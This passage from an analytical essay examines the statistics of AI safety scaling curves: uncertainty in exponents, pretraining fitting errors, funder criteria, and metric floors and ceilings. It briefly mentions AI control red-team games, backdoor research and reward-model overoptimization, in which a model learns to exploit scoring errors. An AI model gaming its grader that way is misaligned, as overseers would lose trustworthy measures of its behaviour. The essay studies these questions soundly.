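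He lists research programs that already aim at this. In a well-designed debate, a longer exchange would give stronger grounds for believing that training encourages honesty. In AI control, one team plays a model trying to cause harm while another team tries to stop it, and more rounds should give a better estimate of how often the harmful model would succeed. He also lists sparse autoencoders, though one team later alleged that the field had over-invested in them. The hope is that an autoencoder first learns the components that matter most for rebuilding a model's activations, then learns the rest with more compute.

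Scaling curves appeal to researchers and funders because a safety technique that cannot use more compute will probably fall behind if the compute behind AI models keeps growing. But Hoogland adds the condition that the result a procedure approaches with unlimited compute must itself be safe. Drawing on a talk by Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, he says theorists should analyze that limit and experimenters should check whether the theory's assumptions hold in practice.

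One theoretical question about debate is whether training on the game's outcomes leads to the equilibrium the theory describes. For deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about its developer's written rules before it answers, Hoogland asks whether the model adopts the rules or learns shallow heuristics. With sparse autoencoders, the problem is what remains unexplained in the part of the activations the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

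A curve cannot answer any of these questions. For example, a model that is learning better heuristics could improve as much as one that is adopting the rules. Hoogland's argument supports looking for techniques that can use more compute, but it does not justify treating a rising curve as evidence that a technique leads to a safe outcome.

One commenter on the post, for example, suggested reinforcement learning from human feedback as another technique that improves with compute, then pointed to reward-model overoptimization. As training continues, the score keeps rising but the true quality of the answers eventually falls, because the model has learned to exploit errors in the scoring. A plot of the score alone would show improvement throughout. The commenter added that a larger reward model narrows the gap between the score and the true quality, so compute does help, provided that it is used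 for the reward model.

Another commenter doubted that the post said anything new, since researchers already call this kind of work "scalable" alignment. The reply was that "scalable oversight" means extending human-level supervision to systems with superhuman abilities, which is not necessarily the same as reliably turning compute into better alignment. Techniques such as debate often do both, but researchers tend to hope for the second without saying so. The difference matters to funders because a technique might use compute very efficiently on today's models and still fail once the supervised model is much more capable than its supervisor.

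### Straight lines and simple pictures

Some of the format's appeal comes from its logarithmic axes. Suppose that a model's failure rate falls by 3 percentage points each time compute grows tenfold, from 30 percent to 27, 24 and 21. This is not a power law, yet on logarithmic axes the best-fitting straight line misses each rate by only about 0.2 percentage points, and its $R^2$, the share of the variation that the line accounts for, is 0.997. If each rate came from 1,000 test prompts, the sampling error would be about 1.4 percentage points, so no one could detect the curvature.

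The two formulas diverge only outside the range of the data. After six further tenfold increases in compute, the true rule gives a failure rate of 3 percent and the fitted power law gives about 10 percent. The power law is too pessimistic in this case, but it could as easily be too optimistic if the true rule were different. A straight line may appear only because the axes compress differences, but readers tend to see it as a sign that researchers have found a regularity.

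Logarithmic axes also make large extrapolations look small. On such an axis, $1 million is as far from $10 million as $10,000 is from $100,000. A dashed line that extends a plot by a quarter of its width can therefore represent many times more spending than the researchers' total so far.

A single figure is also much easier to read than the methods behind it. What a safety curve means depends on details such as which prompts the researchers used and what they counted as a failure, and these are usually elsewhere in the paper. Someone who saw only one of Wu and colleagues' two plots would have had no reason to suspect that another definition of failure reversed the slope.

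It would go too far to claim that people believe almost anything with a graph attached. The best-known evidence for that claim is a set of experiments that Aner Tal and Brian Wansink published in 2014. In one, people read a short text about a new drug that reduced the share of people catching a cold from 87 to 47 percent. Some also saw a bar chart of the same two numbers. Of the 31 people who saw no chart, 10 said the drug did not really reduce illness, compared with 1 of the 29 who saw it. Newswise's *Blinded by Non-Science*, a press release from Cornell University, publicized the 96.6 percent belief rate among people who saw the chart. Tal repeated the general claim that even trivial graphs persuade in The Jury Expert's *Looks Like Science, Must Be True* (2015).

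Tal and Wansink thought the chart worked by making the text look scientific. Another possible explanation is that it helped people understand how large the drug's effect was. Dragicevic and Jansen tested this in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?* (2018), with four replications and 623 participants. They kept the original questions and added a test of understanding. For the drug above, participants were asked to imagine 20 people who would all have caught a cold without it, and to estimate how many would still catch one with it. The right answer is about 11 (20 × 47/87).

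The effect on persuasion did not reappear. In the first replication, 90 percent of participants who did not see the chart believed that the drug worked, compared with 87 percent of those who did. The second and third replications, which used a smaller drug effect, showed no sign of persuasion either. The researchers ran the fourth with US participants, in case nationality explained the difference, and found strong evidence that the chart made people more skeptical.

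The results for understanding were somewhat better, though uneven. In the first replication, the average error on the comprehension test with the chart was 0.65 times the error without it (95 percent confidence interval 0.44 to 0.98). The ratios in the other three were 0.91, 0.78 and 0.97, and their intervals all included 1, the value for no difference. Combining the four, Dragicevic and Jansen concluded that the chart probably helped understanding a little and very likely reduced persuasion.

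They could not explain why their results differed from the original ones. They still accept that charts can persuade in some contexts, and cite a 2014 study by Pandey and colleagues as solid evidence, although that study did not determine whether people responded to the information in the charts or to their appearance. They also cite an experiment in which nonsense mathematics raised the perceived quality of research abstracts. That finding may apply more closely to scaling laws, which are usually presented with a formula.

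The replications were larger than the original experiments and tested the chart's possible effects much more carefully, so the simple claim that graphs persuade by looking scientific is poorly supported. But none of these experiments tested AI safety funders or used scaling curves. The participants were mostly online workers who spent about two minutes on a task about a fictional drug, and the chart had two bars. A grantmaker with technical training might be much more or much less persuaded by a plot that includes an extrapolation.

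### What funders ask for

Published calls for proposals contain little sign that funders require scaling curves, though such a requirement would give researchers an obvious incentive to produce them. In 2025, Open Philanthropy, now known as Coefficient Giving, offered roughly $40 million over five months through *A Call for AI Safety Research*, also published as *Request for Proposals*. The call opens with a trend in AI capabilities, which it uses to explain why safety research is urgent. It expects more capable AI to come from "the same steady progress we've seen for the last few years", but adds that no one knows how long the trend will last.

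Open Philanthropy's (2025) guide to the call's 21 research areas sets out what proposals should contain. For example, control evaluations need realistic tasks and a strong team of attackers, and work on backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) must give the attacker full access to the model's parameters. These criteria require a hard test but include nothing about trends across scales. In the entry on preventing a model's worst behavior, the closest thing to a request for scaling evidence is a suggested project that would extend earlier techniques to new settings "and/or to larger models".

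Open Philanthropy does consider scale when deciding which problems it wants researchers to study. It prefers work on cases where a model competently pursues a forbidden goal over cases where the model merely makes a mistake, because it expects mistakes to become rarer as models become more capable. Applicants do not have to support this expectation with a scaling curve.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, took a similar approach in the Alignment Project, an international fund launched in 2025. *How to apply* lists five criteria for the first round, none of which mentions scaling: whether a proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team and its requested resources are likely to deliver. *Our priority research areas* runs from the most theoretical areas to the most empirical, and a theoretical project may have nothing to plot against scale.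 The Alignment Project also says it deliberately favors areas that the AI safety community "currently underrates", which should count against funding a technique because its curves are fashionable.

According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, first-stage applicants outlined their project in at most 500 words, linked to a profile showing their career history, and listed up to five relevant research outputs. First-stage decisions were scheduled for one week after the deadline. A striking earlier result could have helped an applicant at this stage, but those who passed then had four weeks to develop a full proposal with an expert sponsor before a panel assessed it. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports that the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects.

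Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that also supports the Alignment Project, comes closest to asking for scaling evidence. Its 2026 research agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, includes "Safety scaling laws" among its prioritized questions. The agenda asks how risk-relevant properties, such as a model's autonomy and the length of the tasks it can complete, "scale with model size, inference-time compute, and scaffolding" (the software and tools around a model). It also asks when new kinds of failure appear that would undermine existing oversight. These questions ask applicants to measure how the risks grow, rather than to show that a safety technique improves.

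The agenda demands more of methods for supervising models after deployment, which "must be able to scale indefinitely as the capability gap grows" between the supervisor and the stronger model. No finite set of measurements could establish this, and Schmidt Sciences lists as an open question what argument would justify relying on an evaluation outside the settings where researchers tested it. It also wants evaluations that predict how models behave in deployment and stay informative when developers optimize against them. An applicant would need much more than a fitted line to meet these requests.

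In the accompanying call, Schmidt Sciences offers grants in two tiers, one up to $1 million and the other from $1 million to more than $5 million. It is most interested in ambitious proposals for the larger tier, ones that would "change what the field believes is possible". A steep curve is a convenient way to support an ambitious promise, though Schmidt Sciences does not ask for a curve in the call.

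Funders publish their criteria in calls for proposals, but reviewers may give a good curve more weight than those criteria suggest. Some practitioners, citing their own observations and conversations with funders, believe that most grant decisions in AI safety depend on superficial markers and that grantmakers seldom examine the technical details. Others think the field's funders have generally understood the problem well enough to pick out useful work. Both views are opinions from online discussion, without data on actual decisions.

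Some also think alignment research lacks a good test of success, like clinical trials in medicine, so the field could come to reward work that isn't useful. Others reply that experimental areas such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, get fairly good feedback. The pessimists answer that the most dangerous problems lack such feedback. If they are right, funders will most welcome a clean curve where they have the fewest other ways to judge a technique, which is also where they will find it hardest to tell whether the curve is misleading.

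## How many measurements a fit needs, and over what range

A safety curve's forecast for larger models depends mostly on the fitted exponent, whatever the curve has on its axes. The data determine that exponent more precisely when they include more model sizes, cover a wider range of sizes, and scatter less around the line. Most safety curves are weak on at least one of these counts.

### The uncertainty of a slope

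A fitted exponent is the slope of a line on logarithmic axes, and the uncertainty of a slope is a standard result in statistics. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* uses that result to plan measurements of required safety spending, but it applies to any power law fitted as a straight line. For $m$ model sizes, evenly spaced on the logarithmic axis over $R$ factors of ten, the 95 percent interval extends on each side of the estimated exponent by

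$$h = \frac{t_{m-2}\,\sigma}{\sqrt{S_{xx}}}, \qquad S_{xx} = (R \ln 10)^2\,\frac{m(m+1)}{12(m-1)}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the scatter, the typical distance of a measurement from the line in natural-logarithm units. A scatter of 0.3 means measurements typically fall about 26 percent below the line or 35 percent above it. $S_{xx}$ is the sum of the squared distances of the log sizes from their average, so it grows with more sizes or a wider range.

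The multiplier $t_{m-2}$ comes from Student's t-distribution and allows for the uncertainty in estimating the scatter from the same few points. A line has two constants, so $m-2$ measurements are left to estimate the scatter. The multiplier is 3.18 for five sizes, 4.30 for four and 12.7 for three. With two sizes, no measurements are left over, so the formula gives no interval.

For five sizes over a 100-fold range, $S_{xx}$ is $(2 \times 2.303)^2 \times 30/48$, or about 13.3, and its square root is 3.64. Dividing 3.18 by 3.64 gives a half-width of $0.87\sigma$. A scatter of 0.3 therefore makes the exponent uncertain by about ±0.26. The table applies the formula to other designs.

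| Sizes | Range | Half-width | Half-width if scatter is 0.3 | Scatter needed for ±0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100-fold | 3.90σ | ±1.17 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 100-fold | 1.25σ | ±0.38 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 10-fold | 1.75σ | ±0.52 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 100-fold | 0.87σ | ±0.26 | 0.11 |
| 7 | 100-fold | 0.63σ | ±0.19 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 160-fold | 0.52σ | ±0.16 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 10,000-fold | 0.44σ | ±0.13 | 0.23 |

An error of 0.26 in an exponent has a larger effect as models grow. If the spending a technique needs grows with model size at an exponent of 0.5 ± 0.26, a model 100 times larger could need anywhere from 3 to 33 times the spending. A fit to only three model sizes is almost useless, because the interval around the same estimate of 0.5 runs from −0.67 to 1.67. That range includes both a technique that gets cheaper as models grow and one that soon becomes unaffordable.

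Widening the range of sizes helps more than adding sizes within it. Going from five sizes to ten within the same 100-fold range reduces the half-width from 0.87σ to 0.50σ, while spreading the original five over a 10,000-fold range reduces it to 0.44σ. By this standard, the two early Anthropic studies were well designed, since seven sizes over a 4,000-fold range determine a slope to within 0.35σ.

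The scatter may also be larger than 0.3. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* reanalyzed public data on adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacked inputs. It found a scatter of 0.59 in the required compute, typically a factor of 1.8 in either direction.

### Repeated runs and changing recipes

Researchers with access to only a few model sizes often train each one several times, with different random seeds. This reduces the scatter from chance within a run, but not the deviations specific to a size. In the open model family Qwen2.5, for example, the sizes differ in architecture and pretraining settings as well as in parameter count. If one size is unusually easy to correct, it will stay that way under every seed, because every safety-training run at that size starts from the same pretrained model.

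Suppose, for illustration, that the deviation shared by all runs at a given size is 0.25 and the deviation between runs at the same size is 0.2. One run at each of five sizes then gives a total scatter of $\sqrt{0.25^2 + 0.2^2}$, or 0.32, and a half-width of 0.28 over a 100-fold range. Ten runs at each of the five sizes reduce the scatter only to 0.26 and the half-width to 0.23. One run at each of ten sizes reduces the half-width to 0.16, with 10 runs instead of 50.

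The repeated runs do more harm if researchers treat all 50 as independent points. The formula for a slope then gives a half-width of about 0.06, a quarter of the true one, and the plot looks convincing. To avoid this, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* recommends resampling whole sizes, along with prompts, attacks and seeds, when estimating uncertainty.

Checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, have a similar problem. A single run can supply dozens, but they share a seed, a size and most of their training. Li and colleagues added checkpoints from the middle of each run to pretraining fits. This sometimes made the fits more stable, but the benefit depended on other choices.

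Adding runs also cannot correct for a training recipe that changes with model size. In the adversarial-training data that Howe and colleagues released, the smallest model trained for 60 rounds and the largest for 5, to keep the compute similar. The attacks grew stronger over those rounds, so small models took longer to reach the strong ones. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* acknowledges that this probably inflated the compute measured for small models and made the exponent look too low. Only the four smallest models shared a recipe, and the interval for their exponent ran from −0.37 to 0.87, too wide to show whether the original estimate was too low.

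A bias like this changes the fitted exponent without adding scatter. If a recipe doubles the measured cost at the bottom of a 100-fold range, and the excess shrinks steadily to zero at the top, the exponent falls by 0.15, but the points still lie on a straight line and the calculated interval stays the same width.

Using identical settings at every size is no solution either. A fair comparison needs the same tuning effort at every size, because the best settings can change with size. Li and colleagues trained language models with 12 million to 1 billion parameters and found that the best learning rate for the smallest was four times the best rate for the largest. When they fitted scaling laws to models that all used one rate, the results varied dramatically with the rate they chose. The closest fit came from models trained at the best rate for the largest model, which left the small models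 poorly tuned. A small fitting error therefore does not show that the models were tuned well at every size.

### How pretraining fits went wrong

Pretraining researchers have far more measurements and still made serious mistakes. Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams both had clean curves, yet they disagreed about how to divide compute between parameters and training data. Hoffmann's team attributed part of the difference to the learning-rate schedule, but Li and colleagues note that the studies differed in so many procedures that it was hard to tell which were responsible.

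In 2024, Porian and colleagues adjusted such details one by one until they could reproduce both results. They traced the difference partly to the length of the warmup, the opening stretch of training in which the learning rate rises from near zero. A warmup of fixed length takes up a larger share of a short run than of a long one. They found that the training settings and the way each team counted parameters and compute also mattered.

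A fit can depend on whether the parameter count includes embedding parameters, the table that turns each token into an input for the network. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 512 numbers per token, the table has 25.6 million entries, more than a third of a 70-million-parameter model. A 70-billion-parameter model might use 8,192 numbers per token, but its table would be less than 1 percent of the total. Leaving out the table therefore moves small models along the horizontal axis but hardly moves large ones. When Li and colleagues refitted Porian's data without counting embedding parameters, the law changed substantially, and the difference grew at larger scales. Leaving embeddings out of the compute count had very little effect.

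All of these details affect small and large models differently, so they change the slope of the fitted line without increasing the scatter around it. Safety researchers have more such details to get right because they must choose an attack and a grader as well as a training recipe.

The Chinchilla study had a different problem, which was in how it fitted its curve. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered data on 245 of its runs from the positions and colors of points in a published figure, excluded five outliers, and repeated the third of the study's three methods. The original constants from that method implied an ideal ratio of about 70 training tokens per parameter, but the other two methods gave about 20, which was also the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The new fit gave about 20 as well.

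The original optimizer, the program that searches for the best constants, had stopped too early. Hoffmann's team had averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made the quantity being minimized so small that the remaining improvements fell below the program's threshold for stopping. One of the study's lead authors confirmed this.

Stopping the fit too early also made the reported uncertainty far too small. The study estimated uncertainty by refitting the law to resampled data, but each refit also stopped early and barely moved from its starting point. The resulting range for the exponent that sets how model size should grow with compute was 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated a standard error of 0.018, which makes the interval about 50 times wider. They calculated that the published precision would have required about 600,000 training runs, while the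 study probably had fewer than 500.

Even rounding the data exponent had a visible effect. The study printed it as 0.28, but its source file contained 0.2849. For a model trained on 100 billion tokens, the rounded value makes the penalty for limited data about 13 percent too large. For Chinchilla, using 0.2849 lowers the penalty from 0.163 to 0.142 nats.

Outsiders could find these errors because the figure contained recoverable data, which is uncommon. Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 45 fitted a quantified law, but only 28 described how they fitted it, 19 supplied analysis code, and 17 released scores or checkpoints. Many did not report how many points they used for each fit. Those that did used from 4 to several hundred, with most using fewer than 50. A majority reported no meaningful validation of the law.

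Li and colleagues also showed that the range of the data can determine the ideal ratio of tokens to parameters that a fit predicts. For large compute budgets, the fits put this ratio below 18 when they included only models trained on at most 18 tokens per parameter, and above 22 when they included only models trained on at least 22. Removing all models above about 100 million parameters also shifted the predicted ratio a great deal.

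### Different fits to the same data

Correcting the optimizer and reporting every detail would still leave some ambiguity. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) asked how many different laws fit the same pretraining data about equally well. They used four real datasets of 81 to 149 runs each, including data recovered from the Chinchilla and Llama 3 papers, and fitted the usual formula, which has a floor, a parameter term and a data term. The standard method searches from many initial guesses, here 3,125, and keeps the constants with the smallest error.

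They then looked for other constants that fitted the data at least as well, and kept those that predicted the highest and lowest losses at 300 times the largest compute in the data. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between these two curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset. A lab using one curve could budget $10 million for a result that would cost at least $140 million according to the other.

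Part of this range comes from imperfect fitting. The standard fits had errors between 2 and 180 percent above the smallest possible, so a better search would exclude some of the alternatives. But Mlodozeniec and Frei could not search exhaustively for the extreme curves, so the true range among fits this good is at least as wide as the one they found. They also built an artificial example in which better fitting does not help, with ten points over a 10,000-fold range of compute and 2 percent noise. Two fits to these points have errors that differ by less than 0.12 percent, yet at 300 times the largest compute, their estimates of the compute needed differ by a factor of about 75. The example was designed to be ambiguous, but few safety curves have data that good.

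These results are compatible with the accurate loss forecasts in earlier studies because loss changes slowly with compute. Under the Chinchilla constants, using 14 times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about a third, but at Chinchilla's scale this lowers the total loss by only about 4 percent. Two curves can therefore predict nearly the same loss for a given budget but very different budgets for a given loss. Estimating how much spending will bring a failure rate below a fixed level is the second kind of prediction, which has the larger uncertainty.

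Three to five points are too few to determine even the form of the law. The table shows a hypothetical technique whose failure rate follows $2 + 18\,s^{-0.33}$ percent, where $s$ is spending in units of the smallest budget. Researchers measure the failure rate at the first five budgets and fit a pure power law, without the 2 percent floor.

| Spending | True failure rate | Fitted power law |
|---|---|---|
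| 1 | 20.0% | 19.6% |
| 3.2 | 14.3% | 14.4% |
| 10 | 10.4% | 10.7% |
| 32 | 7.8% | 7.9% |
| 100 | 5.9% | 5.8% |
| 10,000 (extrapolated) | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (extrapolated) | 2.2% | 0.5% |

Over the measured range, the two columns never differ by more than half a percentage point, and a test of 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 0.7 to 1.3 points. So no one could choose between the formulas from these data. But the power law predicts a failure rate of 1 percent at about 78,000 times the smallest budget, and the true rate never falls that low.

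Other formulas would fit as well. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) uses power laws that can bend from one slope to another, because real scaling curves sometimes do. In its notation, a curve with one bend has five constants, or six with a floor, so five measurements would leave none to test the fit. A researcher with so few measurements has to assume a simple form, and the forecast then depends on that assumption as much as on the data. The limits of the metric, such as 0 and 100 percent for a failure rate, also constrain the curve's shape.

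### Prediction at a larger scale

Researchers can choose between formulas that fit equally well by using each one to predict a result outside the fitted range and then measuring that result. Caballero and colleagues do this throughout their paper, fitting each formula to some of the points and scoring it on the points they held out. They report that their own formula extrapolates considerably better than its rivals. This score is much more informative than closeness of fit, because extra constants always let a curve follow the fitted points more closely but do not necessarily help it predict new ones.

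The held-out model must be far enough from the tested range that the candidate formulas give measurably different forecasts. In the invented example, the two forecasts for a budget ten times the largest tested are 3.8 and 3.2 percent. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error of the measured rate is about 0.6 points, as large as the difference. At 100 times the largest budget, the forecasts are 2.9 and 1.7 percent, and 10,000 prompts would bring the standard error below 0.2 points. This test could distinguish the formulas, but it would cost far more than all the earlier measurements combined.

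Pretraining researchers sometimes train models well beyond the fitted range to test a curve. One of the datasets that Mlodozeniec and Frei used comes from Delphi, an open set of language models. Its developers trained 81 models for the fit and seven larger ones to check extrapolations of up to about 300 times the compute. Results at that distance can rule out many curves that fit the 81 smaller models.

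Safety researchers can at least leave out their largest model and predict its result from the others. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* did this in its reanalysis of adversarial training, and the observed costs for the largest of eight models fell within the predicted 95 percent interval. Dropping any one size also changed the exponent very little. The successful prediction is better evidence than a close fit to all eight sizes, but with a scatter of 0.59 the interval runs from roughly a quarter of the predicted cost to four times it, so a badly wrong law could have passed the same test.

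OpenAI made its forecast for GPT-4 before anyone knew the result. Such a forecast is stronger evidence than one made afterwards, because researchers who already know the result can try several formulas and report the one that happened to predict it.

### When a rough trend is enough

Most funders cannot wait for a 100-fold extrapolation test, and many don't need one. A grantmaker deciding whether to spend $100,000 on the next experiment mainly wants to know whether a technique is promising enough to study further. If the trend is wrong, the grantmaker loses only the grant, and the new measurements will probably reveal the mistake. Requiring eight sizes before any funding would also exclude new techniques, whose inventors can seldom afford so many runs.

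Such a decision needs a more precise estimate the closer the estimate is to the point where the decision would change. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, that point is an exponent of 1, above which required spending grows faster than a budget proportional to model size. The paper adds a margin of 0.1, so the whole interval must lie below 0.9 before it concludes that scaling helps. Five model sizes that give a half-width of 0.26 are enough if the estimate is 0.5, because the interval ends at 0.76. If the estimate is 0.75, the interval reaches 1.01 and five sizes are not enough to decide.

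This is a good defense of rough curves for small grants, but it covers only random error. A recipe that favors the larger models can move an estimate across the threshold, however tolerant the decision rule is. Rough curves are also unreliable when several kinds of failure contribute to the cost. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* proves that if each kind follows its own power law, the total bends upward on logarithmic axes, so a line fitted to small models underestimates the cost for large ones.

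The error can be large. If the total cost is $100N^{0.3} + N^{1.2}$, with $N$ measured relative to the smallest model, a fit to five sizes from 1 to 100 gives an exponent of 0.40, and every point lies within about 11 percent of the line. By $N = 10{,}000$ the true cost is about 18 times the forecast, because the second term is then much larger than the first. The slope between the two largest sizes in the fit is already 0.55, which is a warning sign. The paper advises researchers to report this last slope next to the overall fit, though with a scatter of 0.3 a difference of 0.15 could easily be chance. A funder can reasonably pay for the next larger model on this evidence, but the evidence would not justify a plan that depends on the forecast at $N = 10{,}000$.

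## What happens when the metric has a floor and a ceiling

The metric limits how well a fit can forecast, as do the number and range of measurements. Most safety curves plot a rate between 0 and 100 percent, so the trend has to bend before it reaches either bound. A bend can mean that the technique is losing its effect, but wrong labels or too few test prompts can also cause one.

### Equal progress and shrinking gains

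In an invented example, a model fails a safety test 50 percent of the time at the smallest compute budget. Four successive tenfold increases in compute lower the failure rate to 26.9, 11.9, 4.7 and 1.8 percent. The first increase lowers it by 23 percentage points and the last by only 3, so the technique seems to yield diminishing returns.

The odds of failure suggest otherwise. For a failure rate $p$ the odds are $p/(1-p)$, and every tenfold increase in this example divides them by 2.72. Their natural logarithm, the log-odds, therefore falls by 1 each time, in a straight line:

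$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = -\log_{10} C$$

Here $C$ is compute in units of the smallest budget. Log-odds map the interval between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line, so a straight line in log-odds never predicts a rate below 0 or above 1. The table compares the true rates with the predictions of two other formulas, each fitted to only the first three rates.

| Compute | Log-odds | Failure rate | Straight line in the rate | Power law in the rate |
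|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0% | 48.6% | 51.6% |
| 10 | −1 | 26.9% | 29.6% | 25.2% |
| 100 | −2 | 11.9% | 10.6% | 12.3% |
| 1,000 | −3 | 4.7% | −8.5% | 6.0% |
| 10,000 | −4 | 1.8% | −27.5% | 2.9% |

The straight line fits the three points well, with an $R^2$ of 0.985, but at the next budget it predicts an impossible failure rate of −8.5 percent. The power law is more dangerous because its forecasts are possible, which makes their errors harder to notice. They are too high by about 27 percent at the fourth budget and 63 percent at the fifth. A power law in the odds is not a power law in the rate while failures are common, because the odds and the rate are then far apart. At a 50 percent failure rate the odds are twice the rate, while at 1.8 percent the two differ by less than 2 percent.

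Comparisons between techniques have the same problem. On a linear axis, a cut from 50 to 26.9 percent looks about eight times as large as a cut from 4.7 to 1.8 percent, although both divide the odds by 2.72. Log-odds work perfectly here only because the invented rates follow a logistic curve exactly, which a real technique's rates may not do.

### A plateau that comes from the labels

Suppose next that 2 percent of the test items have the wrong label, so that a safe reply to them counts as a failure and an unsafe one counts as a pass. The measured failure rate is then

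$$q = 0.98\,p + 0.02\,(1-p) = 0.02 + 0.96\,p$$

| Compute | True rate | Measured rate | Log-odds of the measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| 10 | 26.9% | 27.8% | −0.95 |
| 100 | 11.9% | 13.4% | −1.86 |
| 1,000 | 4.7% | 6.6% | −2.66 |
| 10,000 | 1.8% | 3.7% | −3.25 |
| 100,000 | 0.67% | 2.6% | −3.61 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.25% | 2.2% | −3.78 |

Over the last tenfold increase, true failures fall by almost two thirds, but the measured rate falls by only about 15 percent because errors in the answer key keep it above 2 percent. Hoffmann and colleagues added a floor to their formula for pretraining loss, but that floor does not come from answer-key errors. A researcher who added one here might wrongly report that the technique cannot bring failures below 2 percent. Similar errors may explain the flat results for harmful requests that Zaremba and colleagues blamed partly on their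 grader.

The plateau comes entirely from false alarms, the safe replies that the grader counts as failures. If a grader instead misses one in five real failures, every measured rate is 80 percent of the true one, which lowers the line on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope. The slope changes only if the share of missed failures changes with scale. For example, larger models might fail in subtler ways that the grader misses more often, which would make the technique appear to improve faster than it does.

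Someone who knows the share of wrong labels can solve for the true failure rate, but near the floor a small error in that share changes the answer a lot. At a compute budget of 100,000, where the true failure rate is 0.67 percent, an estimate of 1.5 percent wrong labels gives a corrected rate of 1.2 percent, and an estimate of 2.5 percent gives 0.15 percent.

### No failures in 500 trials

Even with perfect labels, a test has to be large enough to catch rare failures. If a model fails independently with probability $p$ on each of $n$ trials, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5 percent and taking logarithms gives

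$$n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. A test with no failures in $n$ trials therefore puts an upper bound of about $3/n$ on the failure rate, with 95 percent confidence. A perfect score on 500 trials is still consistent with a failure rate of 0.6 percent. At that rate, a model that handles a million similar requests a day would fail on 6,000 of them.

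In the invented example, a test of 500 prompts has a 3 percent chance of finding no failures at a compute budget of 100,000, a 29 percent chance at 1,000,000, and a 63 percent chance at 10,000,000. Once the test returns zero, the curve can't fall any further, even if the technique keeps improving. Zaremba and colleagues' attack success rates reached zero in most settings of their web-browsing task, so beyond that point their plot could not have shown further gains in robustness.

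The rule also assumes the trials are independent. Researchers often produce a large test by rewording a few scenarios, and a model may respond the same way to every version of a scenario. If 500 prompts are ten versions each of 50 scenarios and the versions always agree, the effective $n$ is 50 and the bound is about 6 percent.

### A ratio with a ceiling of one

Some safety metrics get their limits from the scores of other models. In weak-to-strong training, a strong model (the student) learns from labels that a weaker model (the teacher) has produced. The setup imitates a future in which people must supervise systems more capable than themselves. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in 2023, along with a metric called performance gap recovered, or PGR:

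$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{teacher's score}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher's score}}$$

The ceiling is the strong model's score when trained on correct labels. A PGR of 0 means the strong model only matches its teacher, and 1 means it reaches the ceiling despite the teacher's poor labels. The ratio can fall below 0 or rise above 1, but in practice 1 is the target.

Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reported new PGR values in April 2026. Two of the company's researchers spent seven days on four promising methods from earlier work and reached a PGR of 0.23. AI agents built on Claude then worked for five more days, a total of 800 agent-hours, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. The student had 4 billion parameters and the teacher half a billion. Anthropic's technical account plots PGR against cumulative research hours for nine agents working in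 parallel, so the curve shows how PGR changes with research effort. It ends almost at the metric's ceiling.

The unrecovered part of the gap fell from 0.77 to 0.03, a factor of about 26. Another 26-fold reduction would raise PGR only from 0.97 to 0.999, a change too small to detect with an ordinary test. Suppose the teacher scores 60 percent on 1,000 questions and the ceiling is 80 percent. The student's score then has a standard error of about 1.3 points, or 0.06 on the PGR scale, before counting the uncertainty in the teacher's score and the ceiling.

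PGR has another weakness when plotted against model size, because the ceiling moves as the student grows. If the teacher scores 60 percent, a student that scores 75 against a ceiling of 80 has a PGR of 0.75, and a larger student that scores 88 against a ceiling of 95 has a PGR of 0.80. The ratio has improved, but the student's shortfall has grown from 5 points to 7. Someone worried about how much ability or good behavior weak supervision loses would want to see the shortfall too.

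A value near 1 also describes only one dataset and one pair of models. According to the headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the results later vanished in production.

### Ten out of ten

Four months after the PGR result, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gave similar agents a broader task. In open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, the agents found training methods that reduced each of the ten kinds of misbehavior they targeted, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks.

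This count is already at its maximum of ten, so much better agents could not score higher, and agents that were only just good enough could score the same. The underlying measurements vary far more. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap between the original model's behavior and a perfect score. A funder tracking progress would learn more from the lowest figure, 26 percent, than from the count.

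For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues computed the closed fraction as

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

where the baseline is the untrained model's score and 1 is the best possible. They then took the geometric mean over the three to five benchmarks for each kind of misbehavior. With closed fractions of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, the geometric mean is 0.4, while the ordinary average is 0.57. If any benchmark stays at its baseline or gets worse, the overall score is zero. This is a sensible way to stop an agent from fixing one benchmark and ignoring the rest, but it adds another floor. A method that does nothing gets the same score as one that nearly solves two benchmarks and slightly worsens a third.

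To leave room for change on each benchmark, Chen and colleagues used a model for a given kind of misbehavior only if its baseline on every benchmark was between 0.05 and 0.9. Among those models, they chose the one with the most room to improve. This is good practice for a single experiment but difficult to carry over to a scaling curve. As they acknowledge, researchers have to reselect benchmarks for each model because the tasks become easier for more capable ones. A curve over model size would then either hit the ceiling or switch to harder benchmarks partway, and after a switch its points would no longer measure the same thing.

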